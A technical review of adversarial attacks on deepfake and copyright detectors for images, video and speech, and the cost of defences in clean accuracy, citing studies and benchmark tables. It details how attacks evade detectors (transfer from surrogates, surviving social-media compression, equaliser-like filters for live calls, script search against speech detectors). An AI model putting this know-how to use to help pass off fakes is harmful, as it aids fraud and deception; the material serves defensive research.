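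Adversarial training has sometimes improved text classifiers too. Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow reported in 2016 that text classifiers, including one for film reviews, became more accurate on clean data when trained on slightly altered embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words. An altered embedding usually doesn't correspond to any real word, so the method probably helps by discouraging the network from memorising its training texts. The classifier may still be vulnerable to an attacker who substitutes words or paraphrases a text.

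### Well-separated classes

Yang and colleagues attribute the loss of accuracy to current training methods. They measured the distance between images of different classes as the largest difference in any single pixel value. In CIFAR-10, the closest training images from different classes were 0.212 of the brightness range apart, while an attacker with a budget of 8/255 can change each pixel by at most 0.031. In all four datasets they examined, the closest images from different classes were at least three times the usual budget apart, excluding a few duplicated or very noisy images.

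If the classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier that assigns each input to the class containing the nearest possible image is always right under changes smaller than r. Such changes leave an image closer to its own class than to any other. In CIFAR-10, r would be 0.106, more than three times the attacker's budget. The task that Tsipras and colleagues invented has no such gap, because its weak features can take any value in either class.

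The proof doesn't provide a way to find this classifier. It uses the distance to every possible image in a class, but a developer has only a sample of those images. The distance measure also counts two photographs as far apart even if they differ greatly at only one pixel.

*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) makes a related point with its "No Free Robustness" theorem. The theorem concerns a family of tasks that each have a perfectly robust classifier, and for which a learning method can always find a classifier with perfect clean accuracy. The paper argues that these two facts don't guarantee that any method can learn a robust classifier from the data.

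Yang and colleagues also found that, in practice, their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network generalised poorly. It classified 99.84% of clean training images correctly but only 83.51% of clean test images, whereas an undefended network's clean accuracy fell only from 100% to 93.81%. Under attack, the adversarially trained network's accuracy fell from about 93% on training images to about 44% on test images, so little of its robustness carried over to new images.

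They tried to narrow the difference with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training so that it can't depend too much on any of them. On photographs of house numbers, dropout raised one TRADES network's clean accuracy from 91.85% to 94.10% and its accuracy under attack from 54.37% to 62.41%. The undefended network's clean accuracy was 96.66%. On CIFAR-10, dropout added less than two points to the clean accuracy of any robust network, and the best of them was still seven points below the undefended one.

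These results show that current methods generalise badly, but a shortage of data would also produce a large difference between training and test results. The two explanations are hard to separate, and both may be right.

### Where the gap stands on image benchmarks

RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended image classifiers, gives some idea of how much extra data helps. It tests each classifier with AutoAttack and lists a lower accuracy if a stronger attack is known. The table shows selected CIFAR-10 results for a budget of 8/255 as of April 2026, when the newest entries were from 2024.

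| Classifier | Extra training images | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended network | None | 94.78% | 0% |
| Adversarial training by Mądry and colleagues | None | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Most robust without extra images | None | 86.10% | 58.09% |
| Most robust with the undefended network's design | 20 million synthetic | 92.16% | 67.73% |
| Most robust overall | 300 million synthetic | 93.68% | 73.71% |

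On CIFAR-10, the most robust classifier trained without extra images is 8.7 percentage points less accurate on clean images than the undefended network. A defended network with the same architecture as the undefended one, trained with 20 million synthetic images, is only 2.6 points less accurate. This suggests that much of the loss comes from too little training data, although the training methods also differ.

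The overall leader, from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), is 1.1 points less accurate on clean images than the undefended network. That gap probably understates the accuracy lost to robustness, because the leader is a much larger network, and an undefended network of that size trained on the same images might also outperform the smaller one. The leader still misclassifies more than a quarter of attacked images.

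Robustness seems to reduce clean accuracy more on CIFAR-100, a similar set of photographs with 100 classes. The most robust CIFAR-100 network on RobustBench has an accuracy of 75.22% on clean images and 42.66% under attack. MixedNUTS, which combines an ordinary network with a robust one, scores 83.08% and 41.80%, a gain of nearly eight points on clean images and a loss of less than one under attack. The leaderboard has no undefended network for CIFAR-100, but this comparison suggests that a robust network on its own loses at least as much clean accuracy as MixedNUTS gains. A similar combination on CIFAR-10 has an accuracy of 95.19% on clean images, slightly above that of the undefended network, and 69.71% under attack.

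Recent methods that don't use extra data have made smaller gains. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, studied borderline training images, which the network classifies correctly but an attacker can push across the decision boundary with less than a tenth of the budget. Weakening the attacks on these images during training hardly affected robustness and, at the right strength, improved clean accuracy. Weakening the attacks on the other images made the network much less robust. The researchers concluded that full-strength attacks on borderline images mostly complicate the decision boundary without improving robustness.

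The method therefore uses weaker attacks on borderline images. It also makes two randomly varied copies of each image, attacks both and blends the results. The network learns to match its output for this blended image to a blend of its outputs for the two unattacked copies.

The table shows the gains over standard adversarial training, in percentage points.

| Dataset and network | Gain in clean accuracy | Gain in accuracy under AutoAttack |
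|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, smaller network | 0.77 | 1.20 |
| CIFAR-10, larger network | 0.05 | 0.80 |
| CIFAR-100, smaller network | 1.97 | 0.63 |

For the smaller network on CIFAR-10, this gave 83.69% accuracy on clean images and 47.94% under attack. Both figures improved together, which is unusual, but the gains are much smaller than those from millions of extra images.

### Whether detectors are a harder case

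The benchmarks above consist of objects and digits, whose class is usually easy to see. An attacker would have to change a picture of a cat a great deal to make it look like a dog to a person. Detectors may have much fainter evidence. Generators are built to produce realistic pictures, so the signs of a fake may be slight regularities spread over many pixels, no larger than the changes an attacker is allowed to make. If so, an attacker could erase them from a fake or add them to an authentic photograph. This is a hypothesis, and the evidence for it is indirect.

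The model from Tsipras and colleagues shows what the hypothesis would imply. Suppose that visible content alone identifies fakes with probability p = 0.6 and that the rest of a detector's accuracy comes from faint traces. A detector with 90% clean accuracy could then have a robust accuracy of at most 0.1 × 0.6/0.4, or 15%. The most robust detector would ignore the traces and be right 60% of the time, with or without an attack. As generators make fewer visible mistakes, p would fall towards 0.5 and the trade-off would get worse.

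The argument from well-separated classes might also fail for detectors. Suppose a generative model reproduces a photograph so closely that no pixel value differs by more than 16/255. With a budget of 8/255, an attacker could turn both the photograph and the copy into the same image halfway between them. No detector could classify both correctly under that attack, however much data it was trained on.

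The main evidence for the hypothesis is that accuracy collapsed in most of the image detectors that Zhang and colleagues trained adversarially. Accuracy didn't collapse when they gave the same type of network the same kind of training on photographs of dogs and cats. In the detection task, the network's internal features never came to contain much information about which clean images were fake. Small attacks also shifted the internal features of ordinarily trained detectors more than those of an ordinarily trained dog-and-cat classifier, as one would expect if detectors rely on fainter cues.

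However, the training loss did not converge in these experiments, so a robust detector might still exist. Mądry and colleagues' training method also failed on small networks but worked on larger ones. More data, a larger network or a budget that starts near zero and grows during training might help detectors too.

Some detectors in the same study avoided the collapse. The clean accuracy of one trained with TRADES fell only from 98.76% to 95.49%, but a PGD attack still fooled it every time. Its small drop is therefore little evidence of how much accuracy a truly robust detector would lose.

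The traces may also be less faint than the hypothesis assumes. De Rosa and colleagues found that detectors built on CLIP relied on broader patterns than convolutional detectors did. A manipulated video may have lip movements that don't match the speech, and small changes to pixels wouldn't correct the mismatch.

Researchers could test the hypothesis by training detectors with budgets that start well below 8/255 and increase gradually, using different amounts of data. If faint traces are the cause, clean accuracy should drop sharply once the budget is large enough to erase them, and more data should not restore it. Detectors that rely on coarser evidence should lose less accuracy. If the training method or a shortage of data is the cause, better methods and larger training sets should recover much of the loss, as they have on CIFAR-10.

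## Image and video detectors: attacks, defences and their cost

In 2020, Carlini and Farid cut a detector's AUC from 0.95 to 0.22 without access to it, by using a surrogate classifier to alter generated images. Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer (2026), in *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples*, call this the pioneering work on such attacks. Attacks on video detectors soon followed. Hussain and colleagues built attacks that survive video compression, and Neekhara and colleagues studied how attacks transfer between winning entries to the DeepFake Detection Challenge, a public competition.

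Later attacks work under more realistic conditions. The defences are harder to judge, because estimates of their effect on clean accuracy range from almost no loss to accuracy no better than guessing. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how researchers trained and tested the detectors.

### Surviving social-media processing

Platforms usually shrink and compress uploaded images, which could wipe out a faint attack before the image reaches a detector. Mavali, Ricker and colleagues simulated two levels of this processing in *Adversarial Robustness of AI-Generated Image Detectors in the Real World* (2024). The medium level, meant to match ordinary social media, shrinks an image to 75% of its size and compresses it as a JPEG. The high level also adds blur and noise and compresses more heavily, as might happen to an image reposted several times.

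The evaluation covered four detectors on 750 generated and 750 authentic images, with a perturbation budget of 8/255. The table shows the AUC of UnivFD, which feeds CLIP's features into a single trained layer. The other three detectors were the surrogates.

| Attack | No processing | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.914 | 0.895 | 0.897 |
| PGD on a surrogate that also uses CLIP | 0.180 | 0.615 | 0.640 |
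| PGD on a convolutional surrogate | 0.805 | 0.851 | 0.683 |
| All three surrogates together | 0.000 | 0.515 | 0.637 |
| All three, with random transformations | 0.001 | 0.060 | 0.479 |
| Universal perturbation from all three | 0.286 | 0.794 | 0.653 |

With one surrogate, the attack did serious damage only if the surrogate shared UnivFD's backbone. Attacking all three surrogates together removed the need to guess which one was closest, but medium processing undid about half of the damage. Random transformations made the attack much harder to undo, probably because they include resizing. They also lowered image quality: on a scale where 100 means identical to the original, the images scored 41, compared with 59 for the plain attack on several surrogates.

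High processing alone can defeat a detector. With no attack, it lowered the AUCs of the two convolutional detectors from about 0.855 to 0.468 and 0.559, while UnivFD hardly changed. The paper's tables give conflicting results for the other three detectors against attacks built on several surrogates, but all of them show large drops.

An AUC near zero overstates how much these attacks would help a forger, because Mavali and colleagues also altered the authentic images to look fake. Suppose a detector scores every fake 0.8 and every authentic photograph 0.2, and an attack can shift a score by 0.4. If the tester alters both kinds, the fakes score 0.4 and the photographs 0.6, so the AUC is 0. If a forger alters only the fakes, they score 0.4 while the photographs stay at 0.2, so the AUC is still 1. A threshold of 0.5 misses the fakes in both cases, but in the second the operator could catch them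 all by lowering it to 0.3.

The researchers also tested a commercial detector on 200 images, using an attack built on all four of their own detectors. The commercial detector's AUC fell from 0.989 to 0.766, and its detection rate at a 5% false positive rate fell from 99% to 30%. The company confirmed the results.

A larger change didn't always help the attacker. On the harder of the two image collections, the commercial detector caught 72% of fakes at a budget of 4/255 and 82% at 8/255, while the share of authentic images it passed fell from 82% to 69%. Mavali and colleagues think this detector classifies strong adversarial noise itself as synthetic. They also criticise *RAID*, the set of stored adversarial images, because its large changes spoil image quality and its developers did not check whether those changes survive compression.

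### Attacking a different kind of detector

Convolutional networks build up their output from small neighbourhoods of pixels, while transformers compare patches across the image, so an attack that disrupts a convolutional network may not affect a transformer. The AADD-2025 challenge at the ACM Multimedia conference provides data for testing whether attacks transfer between the two. Entrants had to alter generated faces to fool deepfake detectors while keeping the images close to the originals.

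*ARMOR++* (Korgialas, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used the challenge's images to test an attack that is run partly by AI models and never queries the target. A vision-language model first marks the areas of a face that look most worth altering. Five attack methods then alter the image in different ways, by changing many pixels, a few pixels, the positions of pixels, the image's frequencies or its arrangement in blocks. A program searches for the mixture of the five results that best fools three convolutional surrogates, and a language model adjusts the methods' settings before the next round.

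The table shows how often three attacks got fakes past two transformer detectors.

| Attack | ViT, low-quality images | ViT, high-quality images | Swin, low-quality images | Swin, high-quality images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM steps with momentum | 6.8% | 4.1% | 5.4% | 2.9% |
| AutoAttack's PGD | 19.6% | 14.9% | 18.3% | 13.1% |
| ARMOR++ | 44.3% | 32.1% | 40.8% | 28.7% |

On the low-quality images, each of the three attacks fooled at least one surrogate every time. An attacker who looks only at the surrogates would therefore think the attacks equally good.

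ARMOR++ also had the advantage that it could raise its budget from 8/255 to 16/255 when it stopped making progress, while the simpler attacks had 8/255. Its successful low-quality images had an average structural similarity of 0.69 to the originals, where 1 means identical, so many of the changes were probably visible. AutoAttack's images were more distorted, at 0.56, so distortion alone can't explain the gap between those two attacks. ARMOR++ also ran its surrogates about 13,400 times per image, compared with 300 for the momentum attack. Even so, the attack stage took only about 75 seconds on one consumer graphics card, not counting the language models.

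All five detectors started from public ImageNet weights. Korgialas and colleagues acknowledge that this may have helped the attacks transfer. Shared pretraining did help attacks transfer in Mamede and colleagues' study of 60 detectors.

### Detectors that have no trained classifier

Some detectors don't learn from examples of fakes at all. Many image generators create a compressed version of a picture first, and a decoder D then expands it into pixels. A matching encoder E does the reverse. If someone passes a picture through both, one that came from this generator should come out almost unchanged, because the decoder can already produce it. A photograph usually changes more. The detector therefore measures

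reconstruction error = distance between x and D(E(x)),

and treats a low error as a sign that x is fake. With several generators' encoders and decoders, it uses the lowest error.

This method needs no training and its verdicts come with a reason, but attackers also have a clear goal. Demchenko and colleagues searched for a small change d that maximises the reconstruction error of x + d. Every step of the calculation has a usable gradient. In a second version of the attack, they maximised the distance between E(x) and E(x + d), so that the compressed version moved away from the region the decoder handles well.

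Some detectors use a generator's encoder and decoder. Someone who made a fake with an open generator already has both, which gives them something close to white-box access to a detector they have never seen. One study tested three such detectors on 100 unaltered photographs and 300 altered fakes from three generators. The AUC generally fell to 0.5 (chance level) or lower once the perturbation budget reached 3/255 or 4/255. Attacks built on one generator's encoder and decoder also worked on detectors that used another's.

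Light JPEG compression helped the detectors slightly by damaging the attack, but heavier compression hurt them because it also blurred the difference between fakes and photographs. The attack on reconstruction error was stronger than the attack on the compressed version, but more noticeable. At a perturbation size of 3/255, it produced a perceptual distance of 0.38 from the original, compared with 0.24 for the other attack.

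Adversarial training is not an obvious fix here because there is no classifier to retrain. One of the detectors, RDD, can also check how well a generator's denoising network handles the compressed image. This check became more reliable on altered fakes as the changes grew, because the attack had pushed the images away from anything the generator would produce. It helped a lot against the attack on the compressed version and much less against the other attack. An attacker who knew about the check could include it when calculating the changes. Demchenko and colleagues leave the design of defences to future work.

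### What video demands of an attacker

A video attack has to work across many frames. If the attacker alters each frame separately, the added pattern changes 25 or 30 times a second and may show up as flicker. Video compression can also remove much of the pattern, because it stores most frames as differences from neighbouring ones and tends to discard faint differences that don't follow the motion in the scene. A change that moves with the face is less visible and more likely to survive compression.

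*CAVALRY-V* (2025) is an attack on models that answer questions about videos. It uses a score, with a maximum of 1, for how closely the added pattern follows the motion. The attack scores above 0.

What looks smooth to a viewer need not look smooth to the model. *From Pretrain to Pain* (2025) describes an attack on general-purpose video models that makes neighbouring frames look unrelated internally. If zₜ is the model's internal description of frame t, the attack tries to increase

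the average over t of [1 − cos(zₜ, zₜ₊₁)],

where cos is the cosine similarity between the two descriptions. Its developers expected that breaking these smooth transitions would confuse other models too. *Rethinking Audio-Visual Adversarial Vulnerability from Temporal and Modality Perspectives* (2025) takes nearly the opposite approach and attacks the features that stay the same over time, which different models are likely to share. It also found that the link between sound and picture reduces the effect of an attack. If this holds for detectors, one that compares lip movements with speech would be harder to fool through the picture alone.

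These studies attacked models that interpret videos, so they don't show which approach works better on detectors. Detectors also differ in how much of a video they examine. The detector of fully generated video in *Beyond Generator-Specific Shortcuts* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines eight frames. A ten-second clip at 30 frames a second has 300. If a detector picked its eight at random and the attacker had altered half the frames in the clip, the chance that all eight were altered would be about 0.4%. The attacker may not need all eight, because the detector combines evidence from them, but leaving many frames unaltered is risky. Altering every frame avoids this risk but takes more computation and gives viewers more chances to notice the changes.

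### Borrowing a robust backbone

Developers can make a detector more robust without adversarially training it on fakes. Mavali and colleagues replaced UnivFD's backbone with RobustCLIP, a version of CLIP that other researchers had trained to keep its features stable under attack, and then trained only the final layer. They tested backbones trained with perturbation budgets of 2/255 and 4/255 against attacks of 8/255.

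| Backbone | Clean AUC | Clean detection at 5% false positives | AUC under the strongest attack | Detection at 5% false positives under that attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 0.914 | 65.9% | 0.001 | 0.0% |
| RobustCLIP, 2/255 | 0.883 | 62.4% | 0.605 | 16.9% |
| RobustCLIP, 4/255 | 0.844 | 54.4% | 0.722 | 29.7% |

The paper's text gives somewhat higher AUCs under attack for the two robust versions, 0.689 and 0.757.

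How much performance the detector loses depends on the measure. With the more robust backbone, the clean AUC fell by 0.07, which the researchers call a slight decrease. But at a 5% false-positive rate, the share of unaltered fakes it caught fell from about two-thirds to just over half. Its accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 fell from 80.9% to 77.7%. With the milder backbone, that accuracy rose to 82.7% even though the AUC fell, so a developer could truthfully report either an improvement or a loss.

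This defence also depends heavily on the attacker not having the same backbone. Zhang and colleagues tested it with white-box attacks on two collections of generated images. PGD cut accuracy from about 80% to about 3% on images from ProGAN, an older generator, and from about 80% to 11% on GenImage, a mixture of eight generators. The ordinary detector's clean accuracy was 98.8% and 91.8%, respectively. Both groups took the robust backbone from earlier work, and an attacker could probably do the same.

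### When adversarial training collapses

Zhang and colleagues also trained four detectors with each of three adversarial training methods: the standard one, TRADES, and RAT, which adds random noise to the network's weights. The table shows clean accuracy for one dataset per detector.

| Detector and images | Ordinary training | Standard adversarial training | TRADES | RAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNNSpot, ProGAN | 99.9% | 50.6% | 50.1% | 50.2% |
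| UnivFD, ProGAN | 98.8% | 69.6% | 95.5% | 98.3% |
| FreqNet, GenImage | 95.8% | 50.0% | 68.5% | 66.2% |
| NPR, GenImage | 95.4% | 61.7% | 51.5% | 60.1% |

Across both datasets, 17 of the 24 retrained detectors classified fewer than 60% of clean images correctly, when guessing would get about half right. Of the other seven, UnivFD trained with RAT lost less than half a percentage point of clean accuracy on ProGAN images, but PGD still cut its accuracy to 0.2%. NPR with standard adversarial training on GenImage best balanced clean accuracy and robustness, but its accuracy of 61.7% on clean images and 52.5% under PGD is too low to be of much use.

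TRIM, which reverses suspicious answers instead of retraining the detector, lowered clean accuracy by 0.6 to 3.5 percentage points on ProGAN and 3.4 to 10.1 points on GenImage, depending on the detector. The larger drop on GenImage is a bad sign for practical use because that collection is more varied.

### When adversarial training seems almost free

*Deepfake detectors are DUMB* reports the opposite result for detectors of manipulated faces. The researchers trained five detectors on FaceForensics++, a standard collection with four kinds of manipulation. They tested the detectors on new images from that collection and on Celeb-DF, which contains a kind of face swap absent from the training data.

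The ordinary detectors were attacked first, using PGD, FGSM and FPBA with a budget of 9/255. FPBA perturbs both pixels and frequencies. In the table, "same" means the surrogate and target were the same detector, and "different" means they had different designs.

| Surrogate and test images | PGD | FGSM | FPBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same, FaceForensics++ | 99.6% | 71.7% | 85.8% |
| Different, FaceForensics++ | 89.8% | 56.5% | 59.9% |
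| Same, Celeb-DF | 65.1% | 48.4% | 45.5% |
| Different, Celeb-DF | 66.7% | 49.2% | 51.5% |

Here, PGD built on a single surrogate transferred far better than AutoAttack's PGD did in Korgialas and colleagues' tests, even though they used three surrogates. A likely reason is that their attacks had to transfer from convolutional surrogates to transformer targets.

The researchers then retrained the detectors in eleven ways. Each training set was 80% clean and 20% altered images, but the sets differed in which attacks and surrogates produced the altered images. The table compares ordinary training with three of the eleven ways. The last three columns give the average success rate of the three attacks.

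| Altered training images | Clean AUC, FaceForensics++ | Clean AUC, Celeb-DF | Same design, FaceForensics++ | Different design, FaceForensics++ | Different design, Celeb-DF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.954 | 0.798 | 85.7% | 68.7% | 55.8% |
| PGD, built on the same design | 0.955 | 0.817 | 20.2% | 34.2% | 59.9% |
| All three attacks, built on the same design | 0.951 | 0.821 | 1.1% | 20.1% | 60.8% |
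| All three attacks, built on all five designs | 0.943 | 0.829 | 5.2% | 6.2% | 57.0% |

The most varied training cut the success rate of attacks transferred from models of other designs from 68.7% to 6.2%. Clean AUC fell by only 0.011 on FaceForensics++ and rose by 0.031 on Celeb-DF. These figures would be strong evidence against a large trade-off between robustness and clean accuracy, but there are several reasons to think that the defence is weaker than they suggest and that it may reduce clean accuracy more.

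The biggest problem is that the retrained detectors were tested only on attacks built on the five ordinary detectors, the same kind of attack they had seen in training. Even the "same design" column therefore shows attacks built on a detector's undefended predecessor. A real attacker could train surrogates the way the defender did and build new attacks on them. Such attacks did much more damage to Mądry and colleagues' defended network than attacks built on an ordinarily trained copy.

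In the study, training seemed to protect detectors mainly against the attacks it included. When the researchers left out one of the three attacks, that attack succeeded 39% to 40% of the time against other designs, about twice the average for detectors trained on all three. Detectors trained only on FGSM misclassified at most 1.4% of FGSM images built on their own design, but PGD still succeeded up to 72% of the time.

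On Celeb-DF, the protection mostly disappeared. Attacks succeeded 55.8% of the time against ordinary detectors and 57.0% against detectors given the most varied training. Training on FGSM alone raised the rate to 66.0%. The best of the eleven methods, which used FPBA images built on all five designs, lowered it only to 48.9%.

These Celeb-DF figures are hard to interpret. The study counts an attack as successful whenever the detector misclassifies the altered image, and it doesn't say that it excludes images the detector misclassified before the attack. With a clean AUC of only 0.798, ordinary mistakes could account for many of the successes, and a detector that guessed at random would give a 50% success rate. PGD's success rate of only 65.1% with the target's own gradients is also odd, since a white-box attack should work on unfamiliar images too. The test setup may partly explain the low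 rate.

The surrogate and target models were all trained on FaceForensics++, and only the attacked images came from Celeb-DF. The Celeb-DF results therefore don't show what happens when an attacker lacks the defender's training data, although the paper presents them that way.

The drop in clean AUC may also understate the loss in detection. If the scores of fakes and authentic images follow two bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.954 corresponds to catching 52% of fakes at 1% false positives, and an AUC of 0.943 to catching 46%. So a drop of 0.011 could mean missing six more fakes in every hundred. On Celeb-DF, the same calculation gives a rise from 13% to 16%, which still leaves most fakes undetected. Actual scores won't follow these curves exactly, and the study doesn't report detection at a fixed false-positive rate. It also doesn't show whether a threshold chosen before retraining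 would still suit the new scores.

### Why the results differ so much

The share of altered images may explain why training collapsed in one study and not in the other. *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* used training images that were four-fifths clean, and the altered ones were prepared in advance. Standard adversarial training uses only altered images and regenerates them at every step, which makes the task much harder. A network that fails at it may give every image nearly the same score.

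Korgialas and colleagues retrained their ViT detector on batches in which half the images were altered, generating new attacks for each pass through the data. The detector didn't collapse, and its final clean accuracy was 94.6%. Retraining cut ARMOR++'s success rate on low-quality images from 44.3% to 19.8%, and that of AutoAttack's PGD from 19.6% to 6.1%. Resizing each input at random and averaging the outputs was less effective, reducing ARMOR++'s success rate only to 27.6%.

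The detector's accuracy was 98.6% before retraining, which suggests a loss of about four percentage points. But that figure is for fakes only, and the paper doesn't say which images the later figure covers. If the later test included authentic images, some of the new errors could be false positives. The researchers didn't adapt ARMOR++ to either defence, so an attacker who knew about the defences would probably succeed more often than the reported 19.8% and 27.6%.

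Clean images in the training mix can't be the whole explanation, because TRADES also learns from clean images and still collapsed in most of Zhang and colleagues' tests. The type of fake may also matter. A swapped face can leave a visible seam or a mismatch with the rest of the head, whereas a fully generated picture has no border between authentic and fake parts. This difference can't explain Korgialas and colleagues' result, because they worked with generated faces. To help separate these causes, an experiment could train the same detectors on the same images and vary only the share of altered images and how often the attacks are renewed.

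### Training that improves clean accuracy

Adversarial training can make a detector more accurate on clean data if it targets cues the detector should ignore. Zhou and colleagues found that detectors of generated video learn to recognise particular generators, which helps little with videos from a new one. A simple classifier, given an ordinary detector's internal features and only five examples from each of ten generators, correctly identified a video's generator 73.9% of the time.

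Their method, FORGE, disturbs these features during training. The network represents a video as a set of tokens, each a list of numbers describing part of it. For each token, FORGE calculates

priority = relevance to the generator's identity − α · relevance to the real-or-fake decision,

where relevance is the size of the corresponding gradient and α sets how cautious the method is. It alters the 10% of tokens with the highest priority so as to hide which generator made the video. The detector learns from both the clean and altered tokens and has to give the same answer for both.

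Average clean accuracy on 29 sets of videos from generators absent from training rose from 89.1% to 93.9%. On the 18 sets with no close relative in the training data, it rose from 86.3% to 91.9%. Accuracy on familiar generators also rose, from 98.2% to 99.2%. Some new generators remained difficult, including Sora 2, where accuracy rose from 68.1% to 75.2%.

The method's benefit depended on the choice of tokens. When Zhou and colleagues chose tokens without considering their relevance to the real-or-fake decision, average accuracy was 89.0%, no better than without the method. Some of the cues that identify a generator are evidently also evidence that a video is fake, and disturbing them indiscriminately removes that evidence.

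The higher AUC on Celeb-DF in *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* may have a similar cause. Training on altered images could have made the detectors rely less on details specific to FaceForensics++. Some adversarial training may therefore be worthwhile for clean accuracy alone.

Such a detector can still be vulnerable to attack. Zhou and colleagues report F1, which combines the share of fakes caught with the share of flagged videos that are fake. FORGE's average F1 was 0.926 on clean videos but fell to 0.501 under a PGD attack designed for the detector. The same network without FORGE scored 0.249, so the training helped. But on a test set that is half fake, flagging videos by coin toss would score 0.5, and flagging every video would score 0.667.

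## Speech and audio detectors: attacks, defences and their cost

Attacks on speech detectors are more varied than attacks on image detectors. An attacker can add faint noise to a fake recording, pass it through a filter, or have the synthetic voice say something else. A defence against one of these methods may do nothing against the others. Most published tests are white-box. Attacks transferred from a surrogate model usually do less damage than white-box attacks, but the difference varies widely.

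### An early attack on music matching

One early transfer attack on commercial audio systems targeted copyright detection rather than fake detection. Saadatpanah, Shafahi and Goldstein (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Copyright Detection Systems*, altered pop songs so that matching services no longer recognised them. Such services reduce a recording to a fingerprint and compare it with a library of known works. The surrogate was a small neural network that implemented a published fingerprinting method from the song-recognition app Shazam. The method records where the peaks lie in a spectrogram, a chart of how strong each frequency is over time.

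Moving each peak by a single position was enough to fool the surrogate, but an attack that slight would rarely transfer, so the researchers moved the peaks much further. They tested 30-second excerpts of two songs. AudioTag, a music recognition service, failed to identify versions whose changes a listener would not easily notice, while random noise had to be four times as large to have the same effect. Fooling YouTube's Content ID took changes more than three times as large as for AudioTag. These were plainly audible, although people could still recognise the songs at once.

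Two songs are a tiny sample, and Content ID may have changed a lot since 2019. But the attack worked on two closed systems with a surrogate that had not been trained on any data, which suggests the systems relied on similar features.

### Noise, filters and scripts

Attackers add noise to speech much as they do to images. Speech researchers commonly use 16,000 samples a second, so an attacker can change 64,000 values in a four-second recording. The attacker usually must compute the noise separately for each recording, and a slight distortion can make the attack fail.

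Panariello, Ge and colleagues (2023), in *Malafide*, replaced the noise with a single filter that works on many recordings. A filter turns each sample of the waveform into a weighted sum of its neighbours:

new xₜ = xₜ + the sum over j ≠ 0 of mⱼ · xₜ₋ⱼ.

The weights mⱼ stay the same throughout the recording, so the filter acts like an equaliser with fixed settings. The attacker adjusts the weights to raise the detector's average authenticity score over many fakes from one speech generator. The filter works on new fakes of any length from that generator and is fast enough to use during a phone call. One filter in the study weakened several narrow frequency bands, presumably bands containing the traces of synthesis that the detector used. Longer filters give the attacker more control but add audible reverberation.

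The researchers tested three detectors on ASVspoof 2019, a standard collection of authentic and synthetic speech. Two of them, AASIST and RawNet2, have similar early layers, and the third uses wav2vec 2.0, a model pretrained on speech. The table shows equal error rates for filters with 513 weights.

| Filter built on | AASIST | RawNet2 | wav2vec detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0.71% | 3.29% | 1.01% |
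| AASIST | 13.87% | 11.18% | 0.19% |
| RawNet2 | 0.93% | 21.95% | 0.97% |
| wav2vec detector | 0.08% | 11.25% | 6.98% |

Both filters transferred to RawNet2 worked, but no transferred filter did much damage to AASIST or the wav2vec detector. The filter built on AASIST made fakes easier for the wav2vec detector to catch, and the filter built on the wav2vec detector made them easier for AASIST to catch. The linear estimate of transfer predicts this when two models' gradients are more opposed than aligned. An attacker with no feedback from the target wouldn't know that the filter had backfired.

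A longer filter built on AASIST raised RawNet2's EER to 23.93%, higher than any white-box filter did, so the worst case is worse than the white-box figures.

A fraudster may also have to get past a system that checks whether the voice belongs to the right person. Panariello and colleagues combined such a system with each detector and attacked the combinations with 257-weight filters. White-box filters raised the combined EER from 1.23% to 11.21% with AASIST, but only from 1.46% to 1.57% with the wav2vec detector. The researchers think that fooling the wav2vec detector takes so much distortion that the voice no longer matches.

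*FoeGlass* (Dehdashtian, Seidman and colleagues, 2026) searches for scripts to give a speech generator, rather than altering the recording. A language model writes a short script and, where the generator allows it, chooses settings such as voice and speed. The generator produces the audio and the detector scores it. The language model then receives the score and tries again, guided by its best and its most recent failed attempts. If a recording is too similar to an earlier one, the program prompts the model to change the script.

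Each run produced 500 recordings. One detector missed 2% of the speech from the generator xTTS-v2 when the language model wrote scripts without feedback. With feedback, the miss rate rose to 81%, and it reached 96% when the model also started with three examples. Another detector had been trained partly on speech from the generator VITS, yet its miss rate on VITS speech rose from 17% to 74%. The method didn't always raise the miss rate. One detector's miss rate for xTTS-v2 stayed at about 4%, and several detectors missed nearly all the speech from a third generator even without feedback.

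FoeGlass is a query attack because it needs a score for every attempt, so a limit on submissions would slow it down. But an attacker can collect recordings that fool one detector and send them to another. In almost all cases, these transferred recordings fooled the second detector more often than recordings made without feedback did. Some detectors caught every recording made without feedback, so beating that baseline doesn't always mean a high success rate. The eight detectors tested also shared two backbones and two training sets, which probably made transfer easier.

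Developers can also use FoeGlass recordings to train detectors. Fine-tuning a detector called RawNetLite on FoeGlass recordings made with VITS cut its miss rate on new VITS speech from 49.6% to 8.2%, while fine-tuning on speech generated without feedback cut it only to 29.6%. (The paper labels these figures as accuracy, but they make sense only as miss rates.) Fine-tuning AASIST on the same FoeGlass recordings cut its miss rate from 15.2% to 0.2%, although AASIST wasn't used to produce them. The fine-tuned detectors may also flag more authentic speech, but the test contained only fakes. It also didn't include a new FoeGlass attack on the fine-tuned detectors.

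### What a small black-box drop implies

In *Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Audio Deepfake Detection*, Farooq, Khan and colleagues (2025) trained a generative adversarial network (GAN) to alter fake speech. One of its two networks makes small changes to a recording, and the other is trained to distinguish the result from unaltered speech. The first is also trained to fool the surrogate detectors while keeping the waveform close to the original and the transcript the same.

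The paper's summary reports that accuracy fell from 98% to 26% in the white-box setting, from 92% to 54% in the gray-box setting and from 94% to 84% in the black-box setting. In the gray-box setting, the target was a smaller or larger version of a surrogate. Each pair of figures is for a single detector on ASVspoof 2019. The table also covers other detectors and two more speech datasets.

| Detector | Setting | ASVspoof 2019 | In-the-Wild | WaveFake |
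|---|---|---|---|---|
| Res-TSSDNet | White-box | 98.5% → 26.3% | 95.5% → 0.4% | 97.5% → 0.4% |
| Inc-TSSDNet | White-box | 94.5% → 78.0% | 97.9% → 43.9% | 96.4% → 84.6% |
| Inc-TSSDNet, small | Gray-box | 92.2% → 54.4% | 67.3% → 15.0% | 91.8% → 79.7% |
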